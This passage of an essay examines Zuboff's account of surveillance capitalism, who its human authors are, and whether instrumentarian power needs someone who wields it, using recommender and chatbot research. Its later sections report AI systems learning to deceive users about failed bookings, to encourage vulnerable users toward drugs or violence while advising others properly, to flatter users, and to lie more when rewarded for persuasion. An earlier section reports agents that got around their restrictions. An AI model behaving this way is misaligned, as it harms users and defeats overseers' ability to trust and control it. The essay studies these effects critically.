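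Zuboff has since applied the argument to AI. A Spanish HuffPost report from July 2026 on her column in *El País*, *Shoshana Zuboff, profesora emérita de Harvard*, summarizes her view that governments are repeating with AI the mistake they made with the early internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration presented a strategy that left online commerce largely to regulate itself. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT to consumers before public institutions were ready to judge its effects. According to the report, Zuboff concludes that democracies will not last another generation unless they stop accepting the platforms' power as inevitable.

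So Zuboff does not think the outcome is inevitable, but she comes close to inevitabilism about what firms will do without law, since on her account competition leaves them little room for restraint.

### The pauses of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several people who might have been expected to call AI development unstoppable asked to slow it down. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

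OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, Axios reported. In late September, it paused training of its latest models after its agents had got around their restrictions. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had further safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

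These decisions are evidence against the flat doctrine. People schedule and pay for the training of a large model, and they can stop it. At OpenAI they did, although the company had strong commercial reasons to continue. Zuboff writes that men and women made surveillance capitalism and can control it, but "merely choose not to do so". In these cases, some of the people who could control the technology chose to do so.

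The pauses do much less against the claim that competition forces companies to keep going. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, and on September 30 Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. One laboratory had stopped some of its work, but the field had not stopped. Semafor had reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped an earlier promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, which it could do without its rivals, but the pace of the industry depended on an agreement that did not yet exist.

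President Trump declined to supply a binding rule. The Associated Press and CBS News reported his promise never to "stifle" AI and his statement that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His words imply that the country could slow AI down and that he is choosing not to. On September 29 he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The engineer's condition is therefore still unmet, because nobody has the duty to make the companies stop.

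The evidence about surveillance capitalism itself is indirect, because a company willing to stop a machine that threatens it may well keep one that threatens only its users. OpenAI paused because it could not be sure of controlling its systems, a danger to the company as well as to everyone else. It did not give up a profitable use of personal data, and none of the September proposals asked any firm to do so.

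Zuboff tests any such arrangement with three questions: "Who knows? Who decides? Who decides who decides?" In the September pause, OpenAI knew what its agents had done before the public did, decided to stop, and will judge when its safeguards are good enough to start again.

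## Who the human authors are

If people made surveillance capitalism, it should be possible to say who they were and what each of them did. Zuboff sometimes names people, above all Larry Page, and sometimes points to pressures that nobody in particular exerts. The question is hard to answer partly because "author" can mean at least four different things.

*Origination* is having the idea for something and first putting it into practice. *Direction* is setting its current aims. *Benefit* is gaining from it. *Answerability* belongs to people who have the power to change it and whom others can hold to account for it. Neither Zuboff nor her critics divide authorship this way, and the division serves here only to sort what they say.

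The people who invent a system, decide how it is used, profit from it and have the power to end it are often different. Suppose a town uses cameras to fine speeding drivers. An engineer abroad invented the system, the town council decides where the cameras go and how high the fines are, a contractor keeps a share of the money, and the mayor, who faces the voters every four years, could scrap the scheme. A driver who asks who is behind the cameras could truthfully be given any of these four answers.

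Someone is answerable for a policy only if they can change it and can be made to answer questions about it. A press officer has to answer questions about a policy he can't change. A reclusive owner may be able to change it overnight, but nobody can make him answer questions.

Zuboff uses the word "author" more loosely. In her article on collective action, she writes of impenetrable systems "and the interests that author them", and she describes people's behavior as shaped by rewards "authored by market players and the competition for surveillance revenues". The authors here include interests, which are not people; market players, which are usually companies; and competition, which is neither a person nor a company.

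### What Page said and what he kept quiet

Zuboff's best evidence about particular people comes from *I'm Feeling Lucky*, a 2011 memoir by the former Google executive Douglas Edwards. Edwards describes a 2001 session at which the founders discussed what Google was. Page said, "If we did have a category, it would be personal information," and his remarks about cheap sensors and searchable lives followed from that answer.

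Zuboff thinks Page saw further than Eric Schmidt, who credited Hal Varian's early work on the advertising auctions with showing the company that it was "in the auction business". She places Page in the history told by Karl Polanyi, who argued in 1944 that market society rested on three "commodity fictions": people had to treat human life as labor for sale, nature as real estate, and exchange as money. In her account, Page grasped that human experience could be the next such fiction.

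Page's words, as Zuboff quotes them, support less than this. He talks about what people will be able to search and mentions neither advertisers nor predictions. The remark shows that he expected Google to hold a record of people's lives, in the year when the company began using its logs to match advertisements. Zuboff infers the link between the two. What Google did next makes that inference reasonable, but her witness was recalling, ten years later, a conversation rather than a plan.

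The evidence about secrecy is stronger. Edwards calls Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin "hawks" on capturing and keeping data, and writes that Page opposed anything that would "stir the privacy pot and endanger our ability to gather data". Page had doubts about an electronic scroll of live search queries in the reception lobby, and he "tried to kill" an annual conference at which Google summarized the year's search trends. Zuboff calls this a "hiding strategy".

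Edwards also gives another motive, the protection of technological secrets, and Zuboff grants that there are "sound business reasons for hiding the location of your gold mine". A rival could have learned something from the lobby scroll, as could a privacy campaigner. But Page's worry makes sense only if he believed that an alarmed public could interfere, and so that the gathering of data was not inevitable. The evidence against the founders on direction is therefore good, because they set a policy, knew that others might object to it, and tried to keep it out of view.

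A wider group of people originated the logic. Amit Patel saw what the logs could reveal, Varian worked on the auctions, an advertising team did the matching, and impatient investors gave the company a reason to act. Beyond Google, Zuboff's best-known culprit is Sheryl Sandberg, who moved from Google to Facebook in 2008 and worked to make money from what its users disclosed. According to The Nation, Zuboff calls her the "Typhoid Mary" of surveillance capitalism. The nickname is harsh, but it is also lenient, because Mary Mallon, the cook who first had it, carried a disease that she had not invented and that did not make her ill, while Sandberg took a job and made decisions in it.

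To show who benefits, Zuboff compares the leading firms with General Motors. Google's market value reached $532 billion at the end of 2016, and the company had never employed more than 75,000 people. Facebook's reached $332 billion, with a staff that never exceeded 18,000. General Motors was worth $225 billion at its peak in 1965, when it employed 735,000. That is roughly $7 million per employee at Google and $300,000 at General Motors. Few employees share these large gains, but the gains also reach every shareholder and every advertiser whose campaign worked, and most of those people had no part in directing the companies.

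### When the imperatives do the acting

In the same article, Zuboff describes a system that seems to run almost without these people. She writes that surveillance capitalists are "locked in a cycle" of ever more intensive behavior modification, and that the apparatus grows "under the lash of the extraction imperative". She often makes capital the subject of the sentence and gives it desires: "Surveillance capital wants more than your body's coordinates in time and space."

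The definition at the front of Zuboff's 2019 book does not make clear who authored surveillance capitalism. Zuboff calls it a "new economic order", a "parasitic economic logic" and a "rogue mutation of capitalism", among other things. Zygmuntowski's 2022 review, *Surveil and Control*, quotes "a movement" from the same list and finds the definition ambiguous. These nouns imply different kinds of authorship. A movement has leaders, and an order has founders, who may be long gone. A logic is a pattern in what firms do, which they can fall into without anyone having designed it, and a mutation has no author.

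When Zuboff corrects Schmidt by saying that surveillance capitalism retains people's search histories, she credits a logic with something only a company can do. The logic is at most why Google's managers adopted a rule to keep the histories. Anyone who wants to hold somebody responsible has to go back from the logic to the company, and then to the people with power over the rule.

A reviewer for the London School of Economics (LSE 2019) noticed a related tension. Zuboff distances herself from Marxist criticism because she finds it economically determinist, and she opposes Silicon Valley's technological determinism, yet her own theory of history leaves people little say. Morozov (2019) makes this complaint most sharply in *Capitalism's New Clothes*, an essay for *The Baffler*. He cites her remark that asking Google to protect privacy is like asking Henry Ford to make each Model T by hand,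 or like "asking a giraffe to shorten its neck", and concludes that her imperatives are "almost of the evolutionary kind".

Zuboff compares firms to both Ford and a giraffe, but only Ford had a choice. He could have built his cars by hand, though he would have sold very few and might have gone bankrupt. Her case for human authorship requires firms to have a choice too, but her account of the imperatives often makes them sound as if they don't.

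Lipartito describes a kind of evolutionary economics in which competition acts like natural selection. Firms with unprofitable routines disappear, while those with profitable routines grow and take over the losers. A routine can spread this way without anyone intending or even understanding it. He finds a partial version of this thinking in Zuboff's history of capitalism, where new business practices arise because modern individuals need them. He also cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who holds that such an explanation must identify a feedback loop that keeps the practice going without the people involved being aware of it.

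Google meets half of Elster's condition. Advertising revenue paid for more data collection, which in turn improved the advertising. But the people involved were well aware of this feedback loop, and Page was guarding it. Selection alone therefore does not explain Google's conduct. This leaves room for intention, which helps Zuboff's claim.

### The bank in *The Grapes of Wrath*

In the seventh chapter of her book, Zuboff takes up a scene from John Steinbeck's novel about farmers driven off their land in the 1930s. The owners, or their spokesmen, come to tell the tenants to leave. They say they don't like doing it, but "the monster's sick", meaning the bank (chapter reprinted in Malik, 2017, *It's not me, it's the monster*). Wang's *Do Systems Enslave or Empower Us?* quotes the line that concerns Zuboff: "Men made it, but they can't control it."

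Zuboff reverses this line when she replies that men and women made surveillance capitalism and can control it but "merely choose not to do so". One of Steinbeck's tenants had already given a similar reply. He wants to shoot whoever is responsible, and a tractor driver traces his own orders to the bank and the bank's to somewhere in the East, then wonders whether there is anybody to shoot. The tenant answers that men can change a bad thing that men have made.

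The spokesmen are not simply lying, because one who refused to deliver the message would lose his job and another would deliver it. A bank that let its tenants stay might fail while its rivals survived. Zuboff's "merely" is therefore too quick, especially since much of her book explains what happens to firms that fall behind in the race for data. Her sentence also shifts from the people who made surveillance capitalism, who worked at Google, to those who can control it, who are mostly legislators and voters if competition is as fierce as she says.

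### What competition leaves standing

Even if any firm that stopped collecting behavioral data would now lose its advertisers to one that carried on, people started the practice before that pressure existed. On Zuboff's account, no rival was forcing Google to collect the data in 2001. Its investors wanted revenue, but they had not specified this way of raising it. Who started the practice matters for blame and for history, but knowing this doesn't help anyone stop it now, since those people may have left, or may be as unable as anyone else to stop it alone.

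Competition most weakens the case for calling executives authors on the grounds that they direct the firms. If competition would force any new chief executive to set the same aims, naming the current one explains very little. Yet Zuboff's own description of the industry weakens the assumption that executives have no choice. Zuboff (2022) calls the five giants an oligopoly and says that single firms may hold a monopoly or duopoly in particular markets, including online targeted advertising. A wheat farmer has to take the market price, but a company with one serious competitor has some freedom to choose what it does.

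Zygmuntowski points out that Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy reduced the sharing of data with third parties, while Apple's own search advertising grew dramatically. Apple could choose which kind of data collection to restrict. But the restriction it chose was also profitable, so the example gives little evidence about whether the company was free to earn less.

People can still benefit from a process they do not steer, so benefit alone is a poor sign of authorship, just as umbrella makers profit from rain they do not cause. But benefit does show who has a reason to keep the process going and who could afford to repair the damage.

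Under total competition, much of the answerability shifts from managers to legislatures. A manager can explain what the firm does but can't change it without ruining the firm, whereas a legislature can change the rules for every firm at once. Managers are still answerable for lobbying, because competition may force a company to collect data, but it doesn't force the company to fight a law that would bind its rivals equally and so let it stop without being ruined. Zuboff says that the industry's chief achievement has been "its ability to keep law at bay", and Morozov, despite his doubts about her theory, credits her with documenting ruthless lobbying.

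### Morozov, Lucas and the missing capitalists

Morozov thinks that the imperatives explain much less than Zuboff supposes. In a detailed Spanish summary of his essay, cristobalrn (2021) lists three theses that Morozov finds in her book. One is a modest description of how Google and Facebook compete for data. Another is the bold claim that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism, with imperatives that override the old ones. The third is a tautology, which he thinks she uses to fill gaps in the argument: surveillance capitalists practice surveillance capitalism because its imperatives require it.

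Morozov's rival explanation is that technology companies, like all companies, need to secure long-term profits. They do this by outgrowing competitors, pushing costs onto others and using political power, and they collect data where that helps. Amazon uses what it learns from Kindle readers both to recommend books and to advertise. Investors kept backing Uber while it lost billions of dollars a year, and he thinks they were paying for it to beat its competitors, not to accumulate data.

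If Morozov is right, Zuboff is wrong about what compels firms, but she may still be right about who the authors are. Profit-seeking is too general to explain why Google made its money in this way and not another, so the explanation still needs Page, Varian and the rest. Morozov does undermine the idea that firms have a special commitment to surveillance. On his view, they would drop it for cloud computing or AI if those paid better, and he thinks his theory is better partly because it can accommodate the switch.

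Morozov's larger objection is that Zuboff names too few authors. He complains that she treats capitalism as "an aggregate of individual firms responding to imperatives" of technological and social change. He wants an account of relations between capital and labor, the state and the monetary system, and rich and poor countries. Zygmuntowski adds that focusing on managers' personal ethics hides the economic arrangements that lead to their choices. He proposes changing who owns and governs the platforms, so that Facebook's three billion users would control it as a cooperative.

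Rob Lucas makes a different criticism in *The Surveillance Business*, his 2020 essay for New Left Review. He finds that *The Support Economy* (2002), which Zuboff wrote with the businessman Jim Maxmin, organizes the history of business around "Great Men", first the potter Josiah Wedgwood and then Henry Ford. The book credits these founders, although in its account consumers' desires drive the change. Each founder perceived what individual consumers had already begun to want and built a new kind of enterprise around it, and by 2002 the world was waiting for the next such seer.

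In light of Lucas, Zuboff's account of Google looks like the same story gone wrong. A founder of rare insight again discovers a new source of value, but this time he takes it from people instead of giving them what they want. This helps explain why she can portray Page as a decisive inventor and the system as an unstoppable force without feeling a contradiction, since the great men in her work have always acted in line with historical forces.

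Lucas also recalls that Barack Obama's campaigns pioneered data-intensive targeting of voters, and that few people in power worried until some of the same data scientists helped Donald Trump and the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. The techniques had barely changed, but someone else was now directing them. The commentators he has in mind became concerned with authorship only when they disliked who was in charge.

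### States that stood back

Zuboff gave her best answer to these critics in 2022, when she looked for authors outside the firms as well as inside them. She argued that liberal democracies never formed a political vision of the digital century, which left a "void" that the companies filled. She called the absence of public law "the keystone" of surveillance capitalism's existence. If she is right, the competitive race does have human authors, because governments could have stopped it.

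The thesis fits the questions that open Zuboff's article. She asks three elsewhere but four here, and the last is now "Who decides who decides who knows?" She says they concern what knowledge is produced, how it is distributed, what authority governs the distribution, and what power sustains that authority. An engineer at Google might answer the first and a manager the third, which is roughly a question of direction. The last is a question of answerability, meaning who could take the decision away from the manager. Zuboff complains that the giants now control the answers to all four, "though they were never elected to govern".

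Public bodies have sometimes reclaimed a decision from a company. Zuboff begins the section "Who knows?" in *Caveat Usor* with Spain's data protection agency, which in 2011 took up ninety citizens' claims to a "right to be forgotten". Zygmuntowski objects that the information was already posted online and that Google had not harvested it from users, so the case offers little evidence about behavioral surplus. The objection is fair, but the case still shows ordinary people finding an authority that would demand an account from Google on their behalf.

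Inaction can make someone an author when they had the power to act, knew enough to act, and had a duty to. A lifeguard who sees a swimmer drowning and stays in his chair bears some responsibility for the death, but not everyone on the beach who failed to save the swimmer does. Legislators had the power to act and arguably the duty, but they learned enough only later, because Google hid the scale of its business until it went public in 2004. The charge of abdication is therefore weaker for the years before that.

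Governments did not simply stand back, either. Lipartito recalls meeting General Michael Hayden around the time of the September 11 attacks in 2001, when Hayden ran the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service. Hayden was clear that the agency had to start learning from private companies. When a state wants to buy the data that companies can collect, or to copy their methods, its failure to legislate looks less like an oversight. Zuboff partly concedes this. She lists "collusion" beside acquiescence and cynicism, and says that Western democracies were torn between rights and the attractions of social control. But she also calls the result an "accidental dystopia", which is hard to reconcile with collusion.

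"Democracy stood down" has the same fault as "search engines retain", because it names an abstraction instead of the officials involved. Nor does the blame spread evenly over the public. Zuboff cites a 2009 survey in which between 73 and 86 percent of Americans rejected targeted advertising once they learned how companies gathered the data for it. It is hard to see these people as having authored surveillance capitalism by consenting to it.

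Zuboff also explains why their objections had so little effect. Industrial firms needed the population as workers and customers, which gave ordinary people leverage over them. When Parliament imposed the Stamp Act in 1765, American colonists could boycott British goods. Surveillance capitalists sell to other businesses and employ relatively few people, so strikes and boycotts hurt them less. Users who depend on their services also find it hard to leave. Holding these firms accountable therefore depends more on public law.

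Zuboff's 2022 article makes the human authors harder to identify in one further way. She draws on the sociologist Ronald Jepperson, who treats institutionalization as the opposite of action. For him, an institution is well established when its own routines keep it going without anyone mobilizing on its behalf. Once settled, surveillance capitalism would then need no one to direct it from day to day. But when something threatens such an order, Zuboff adds, it is "forced to resort to active measures" to defend itself. People carry out those measures by hiring lobbyists, briefing lawyers and testifying at hearings, so a serious threat to the business is one way to find out who they are.

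### Aims that no member holds

So far a firm's aims have been those of somebody in it, whether a founder, an executive or a board, but they need not be. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organized group can itself be an agent, with judgments and goals that do not simply mirror those of its members. They base this argument on a puzzle about voting.

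The three directors of a hypothetical company must decide whether to keep every customer's location history permanently. They agree that the company should do so only if it would be profitable, it is legal, and customers would stay.

| | Would it pay? | Is it legal? | Would customers stay? | Keep the histories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Head of legal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
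| Head of sales | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director doubts a different condition, so each would reject the plan. But if the board votes on the conditions one at a time, all three pass by two votes to one. A board that commits to acting on those results, perhaps because it wants its decisions to follow from reasons it can state, will keep the histories. It will then hire staff, set targets and defend the policy, even though every director opposed it.

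The directors could notice the result and overrule it, but then the procedure would no longer decide. If they let the result stand, they have accepted the procedure without accepting its result, and the four senses apply to different parties. The company directs the policy, while the directors are answerable for it, because they can change the procedure and a regulator can ask them why they have not.

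Steinbeck's spokesmen therefore had some reason to call the bank something more than men. David Runciman takes a similar idea much further in *The Handover* (2023), treating states and corporations as artificial agents that people built long before computers and now depend on. A company can keep its promises after its founders are dead and pursue an objective that its current staff privately think is foolish.

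A firm can therefore adopt a goal through its own procedures even if no person chose it, and one engineer can slip a goal into a product against company policy without the firm having chosen it. An AI agent's goal is unchosen only if no person and no firm chose it and nobody endorsed it afterwards. An investigator who interviewed everyone at the company and found that none of them wanted the goal would still have to check the minutes to see whether the firm had adopted it.

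## Whether instrumentarian power needs someone who wields it

A firm's minutes can show what it set out to do, but they seldom show how its products affect the people who use them. A product can change how people behave without anyone planning it. However, Zuboff's term for the power to shape behavior, "instrumentarian power," implies that someone is using that power for a purpose.

### Two halves of one definition

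In her 2019 article on collective action, Zuboff defines instrumentarian power as the "instrumentation and instrumentalization of human behavior" in order to modify behavior, predict it, make money from it and control it. *Instrumentation* is the apparatus she calls Big Other, which records, computes and modifies behavior. *Instrumentalization* is a relation between people, in which the "puppet masters" regard everyone else's experience as raw material for their own production.

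A clinic might give a patient a bracelet that detects when she has skipped a pill and buzzes until she takes it. The bracelet records, computes and modifies her behavior, but for her sake. If a drug company then paid the clinic to make the bracelet buzz for a more expensive pill, the same equipment would no longer be used for her sake. Only this second arrangement meets both halves of Zuboff's definition.

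Suppose a video site goes bankrupt after paying for its servers until the end of the year. The staff leave and the advertisers cancel, but the recommendation software keeps picking videos and adjusting its picks to keep people watching. Some viewers become angrier or more credulous. The instrumentation is intact, but there are no puppet masters left, because nobody earns anything from the site, directs it or looks at the results. By Zuboff's definition this is not instrumentarian power, although a viewer would notice no difference after the bankruptcy.

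Just before she defines instrumentarian power, Zuboff writes, "There can be no behavioral modification without the power to make it so." Together with the definition, this implies that wherever a system modifies behavior, someone is treating people as raw material. The bankrupt site is a counterexample, so she has to give up either that sentence or the second half of the definition.

Zuboff could give up the sentence without losing much. She could call the abandoned site a hazard that a power has left behind, like a minefield that still injures people after the army that laid it has disbanded. Giving up the second half would be a much greater loss, because instrumentation alone also covers the clinic's bracelet, and she would no longer have a reason to object to one use and not the other.

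### A distributed power, then a puppet

Zuboff's earlier work tied the power less closely to an owner. In *Big other*, she called it a "distributed and largely uncontested new expression of power". She placed Big Other "somewhere between nature and God" and wrote that the rewards and punishments of "a new kind of invisible hand" were replacing contracts and the rule of law. Adam Smith's invisible hand stands for results that no trader intends. By 2019, she described Big Other as a puppet and surveillance capitalism as its master.

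The 2015 article identifies power with "ownership of the means of behavioral modification," so it does not quite describe a power without an owner. "Distributed" there means that watching and influencing happen everywhere, and something spread out this way can still have an owner, as a supermarket chain has a head office. The article also says that financial or ideological interests shape each person's path. This leaves room for a state or a political movement behind Big Other, whereas the 2019 definition lists making money among the purposes.

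But in 2015 one name covered both the equipment and the power, so equipment that kept running without an owner would still have counted as Big Other. After Zuboff separated the two, equipment that no one controlled no longer counted as power. The earlier version describes the bankrupt site better, but the later one is more useful to someone who wants to know whom to hold responsible, because it focuses on whoever gains.

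### Who discovers that shaping people pays

In Zuboff's history, people discovered that the surest way to predict behavior is to shape it. Firms "gradually came to understand" this once gathering more data was no longer enough.

The people Zuboff quotes talk as if they are changing behavior deliberately. The chief data scientist of a national drugstore chain told her that his company designs automated rewards to adjust its customers' behavior. Even if this works on only five percent, he said, "you've made five percent of people do an action they otherwise wouldn't have done". A software engineer described giving people "data pellets" to select good behaviors, a phrase that recalls the food pellets in B. F. Skinner's experiments on animals.

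Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a similar case in which nobody makes the discovery. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers software built to choose social media posts that maximize clicks. He argues that it can get more clicks by changing what people like than by sending them what they already like, because users with more predictable tastes are easier to satisfy. He suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable. He repeated the argument in his BBC Reith Lectures, and in the New Statesman's account of them (2021), the designers had expected the software to show users more of what they already enjoyed.

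Russell explained in an interview with the World Economic Forum that the software has no concept of a person. It represents each user as a list of perhaps the last thousand posts on the screen, with a note of which ones the user clicked. Training adjusts a "policy", a rule that uses this list to choose the next post, to increase clicks over the long term. If some sequence of posts tends to turn people into heavier clickers, training will favor that sequence, whatever it does to their opinions.

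When the interviewer asked whether someone had built polarization into the algorithms, Russell answered, "I think it's a by-product," and he was willing to believe that the companies had not intended it. He added that an algorithm that earns a lot of money creates pressure inside the company, conscious or not, to leave it alone. He also said that people who make clickbait and disinformation had since learned to exploit the effect.

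With the remark about pressure, Russell's version fits Jon Elster's hidden feedback loop in a way Google's history did not, because Google's founders knew what kept their practice going. There, the change in users brings clicks, the clicks bring revenue, and the revenue protects the software, without any manager having to learn that the users changed.

### Twenty rounds of posts

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone asking for it. A user sees one post per round and clicks a neutral post with probability 0.5. Provocative posts put the user off at first, so for three rounds the probability of a click is only 0.4. From the fourth round on, the user has come to like them, and the probability is 0.8.

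| Rounds counted | Expected clicks, neutral posts | Expected clicks, provocative posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 14.8 |

A system that counts only the next click picks a neutral post. This leaves the user unchanged, so the system faces the same comparison and makes the same choice in every later round. A system that counts all twenty rounds picks provocative posts, because three poor rounds and seventeen good ones yield 1.2 + 13.6 = 14.8 clicks. The two strategies tie at four rounds, and over any longer period changing the user yields more clicks.

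Engineers often set the horizon with a discount factor, a number *g* between 0 and 1 that makes each click count for less than the one before. If the rounds go on forever, the weighted average click rate is 0.5 for neutral posts and 0.4 + 0.4*g*³ for provocative ones. Provocative posts have the higher rate when *g*³ exceeds 0.25, or *g* is above about 0.63.

In the example, people chose to count clicks, set the horizon, let provocative posts into the pool, and decided how much the system could experiment. Nobody told it to change anyone's taste. If it never showed the same user more than three provocative posts in a row, it would record a click rate of 0.4, which would not favor showing more.

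Both halves of Zuboff's definition apply here. The clicks belong to the firm, which sells them, and the firm is using people to get them even if nobody there knows how the extra clicks come about. Similarly, if a landlord pays a contractor to empty a building and never asks how he does it, the contractor is still emptying it for the landlord. Russell's story therefore contradicts Zuboff's history, in which firms "came to understand" what they were doing, but it is consistent with her definition, under which a firm can hold instrumentarian power without knowing how that power affects people.

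The numbers in the example are invented, though, and one can reasonably doubt that they are realistic. Changing people's tastes may be so slow and uncertain that software would always do better by serving the tastes they already have.

### Experiments with simulated users

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a colleague (2022) tested the idea on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. They made users near two other points choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from users there. Users tended to drift toward tastes that their feed would satisfy. One recommender learned to maximize engagement at the next step only, and another learned to maximize it over the whole run.

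The researchers scored the posts that users chose by the users' tastes at that moment, their tastes at the start, and the tastes they would have developed if the posts had come at random. They also trained a version with a penalty for moving users' tastes away from the last two.

| Tastes used for scoring | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the moment of choice | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
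| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random posts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the short-horizon one, but what it gave users was worth nothing by the standards they had started with. The short-horizon recommender moved users in the same direction, though much less, so a short horizon reduces the effect without removing it.

This shows only that Russell's mechanism can work. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setup in which manipulation would be rewarded, and that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens on real platforms. In the interview, Russell similarly called the available evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and he blamed the companies for withholding the data that could settle the question. His warnings in *Human Compatible*, which link these algorithms to a resurgence of fascism, go well beyond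 that evidence.

The penalty, which reduced engagement by about 30 percent, matters more for the question of who wields the power. A company that ran this test on its own feed and kept the unpenalized version to preserve that engagement could no longer call the change in its users a by-product.

Chatbots raise the same problem without any long horizon. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small language model from Meta that had already received safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed, and they gave the chatbot poor ratings when it admitted the error. After training, it told them that the booking had gone through, or asked whether they really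 wanted to make the trip. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and it learned to encourage them because they rated encouragement highly.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapist's users gullible or over-dependent on it, and had the rest reward sound advice. The trained model encouraged the vulnerable users and advised everyone else properly, using clues in their background information to tell them apart. It often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter the training data, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

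The harm appeared in conversations of one or two exchanges, so nobody had to choose a long horizon to produce it. Choosing to train on ratings was enough. It is also harder to say whose ends the chatbot served, because the person it harmed also approved of it. A company selling such a chatbot would have an interest in that approval, since contented users stay, but the experiment had no such company and no real users. The researchers concede that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic, and they base their argument on the 2 percent, since only a few people need to rate this way.

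El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a setting that does include a seller. They had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers chose between pairs of texts, and the researchers trained each model on the winning texts, using two methods. Harmful content became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original, even when they had told the models to stay truthful.

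Most of the rates were low. False claims in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.91 percent to at most 1.43 percent. Disinformation in the same model's social media posts rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, which El and Zou report as an increase of 188.6 percent, while in the other model's posts it fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. Their abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, although in their results the two come from different training methods. The results still support a weaker finding, that rewarding a model for winning customers can make it lie somewhat more often.

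A company that sold goods with such a model would profit from lies it had forbidden. Zuboff's definition fits this case well because it depends on what the customers are to the seller, not on whether the seller approved each method.

### A chatbot that flattered too much

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and within days users complained that it praised poor ideas and encouraged reckless decisions. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28. A few days later, it publicly explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the trials with users looked good, and OpenAI released the update.

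Going by that account, nobody at OpenAI wanted a flatterer. But people there chose the ratings as a signal, overruled the testers and withdrew the model three days later, so the company was still its author in most senses of authorship, with benefit the doubtful one. The flattery won approval in trials but then embarrassed the company, so any gain lasted less than a week.

Some writers would dispute that such effects are unintended. Olof-Ors and Smit (2025), in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, apply Zuboff's theory to chatbots that imitate human warmth. They hold that the changes these chatbots cause in users' habits of thought and need for company are an "intentional outcome of Big Data efforts". They note that people who treat a chatbot as a friend confide more in it, which yields better data, and are less inclined to want it regulated. They also adopt a definition of manipulation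 as covert influence that someone exerts intentionally.

On that definition, GPT-4o did not manipulate anyone unless a person at OpenAI meant it to. Olof-Ors and Smit infer intention mostly from profit, but profit shows only who has a reason to keep an effect once it exists. A review they cite found that a chatbot's human traits can be designed, like a "typing" icon, or arise as a by-product of training on human conversation. We can ask a company why it added the icon, but for a by-product it is better to ask when the company noticed and what it did next. OpenAI, which took three days to respond, compares well with a company that notices and says nothing.

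### Whether the firms control as much as they claim

Other critics doubt that instrumentarian power is as strong as Zuboff says. The writer Cory Doctorow argues in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that technology companies exaggerate their powers of persuasion to sell advertising, and that their real power comes from monopoly. In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' claims about a technology but presents them as threats rather than promises.

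Hafermalz (2021), in *Book Review*, makes this charge against the 2019 book in some detail. She finds that Zuboff relies heavily on product releases and media reports, and uses figurative language just where a reader wants to know what the technology does. Hafermalz asks, half seriously, whether she chose to review the book herself or whether Twitter, Google and Amazon steered her to it for their clients. She mentions advertisers who sued Facebook in 2018 for overstating the reach of its advertisements, and notes that there is little evidence for psychographics, the sorting of people by personality that made the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica famous. She worries that the book may help the firms convince advertisers of their predictive powers.

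In her article, Zuboff quotes a research director at the advisory firm Gartner, who said that connected devices would let businesses move from guaranteeing performance to guaranteeing outcomes. Zuboff comments that a business could guarantee an outcome only if it could bring that outcome about, and she treats the remark as a sign that instrumentarian power is growing. But businesses often promise more than they can deliver. The remark is evidence of what Gartner expected its clients to want.

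Her use of Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion has a similar weakness. She quotes the researchers' conclusion that emotions spread online without people's awareness, but the article doesn't give the size of the effect. For one week in 2012, Facebook left some emotional posts out of the feeds of 689,003 users without their knowledge. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. The largest effect in the study was 0.02 of a standard deviation, far too small to notice in any one person. The researchers also inferred people's feelings from counts of the words they used.

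An effect this small is a long way from guaranteed outcomes, and it should have tempered Zuboff's statement that the goal is now "to automate us". It does not show that such influence is always tiny, because Facebook's intervention was crude and lasted a week, and nobody adjusted it to the individual or trained it on people's reactions. Even a change of one word in a thousand adds up across hundreds of millions of users, although the total does not amount to control over any of them.

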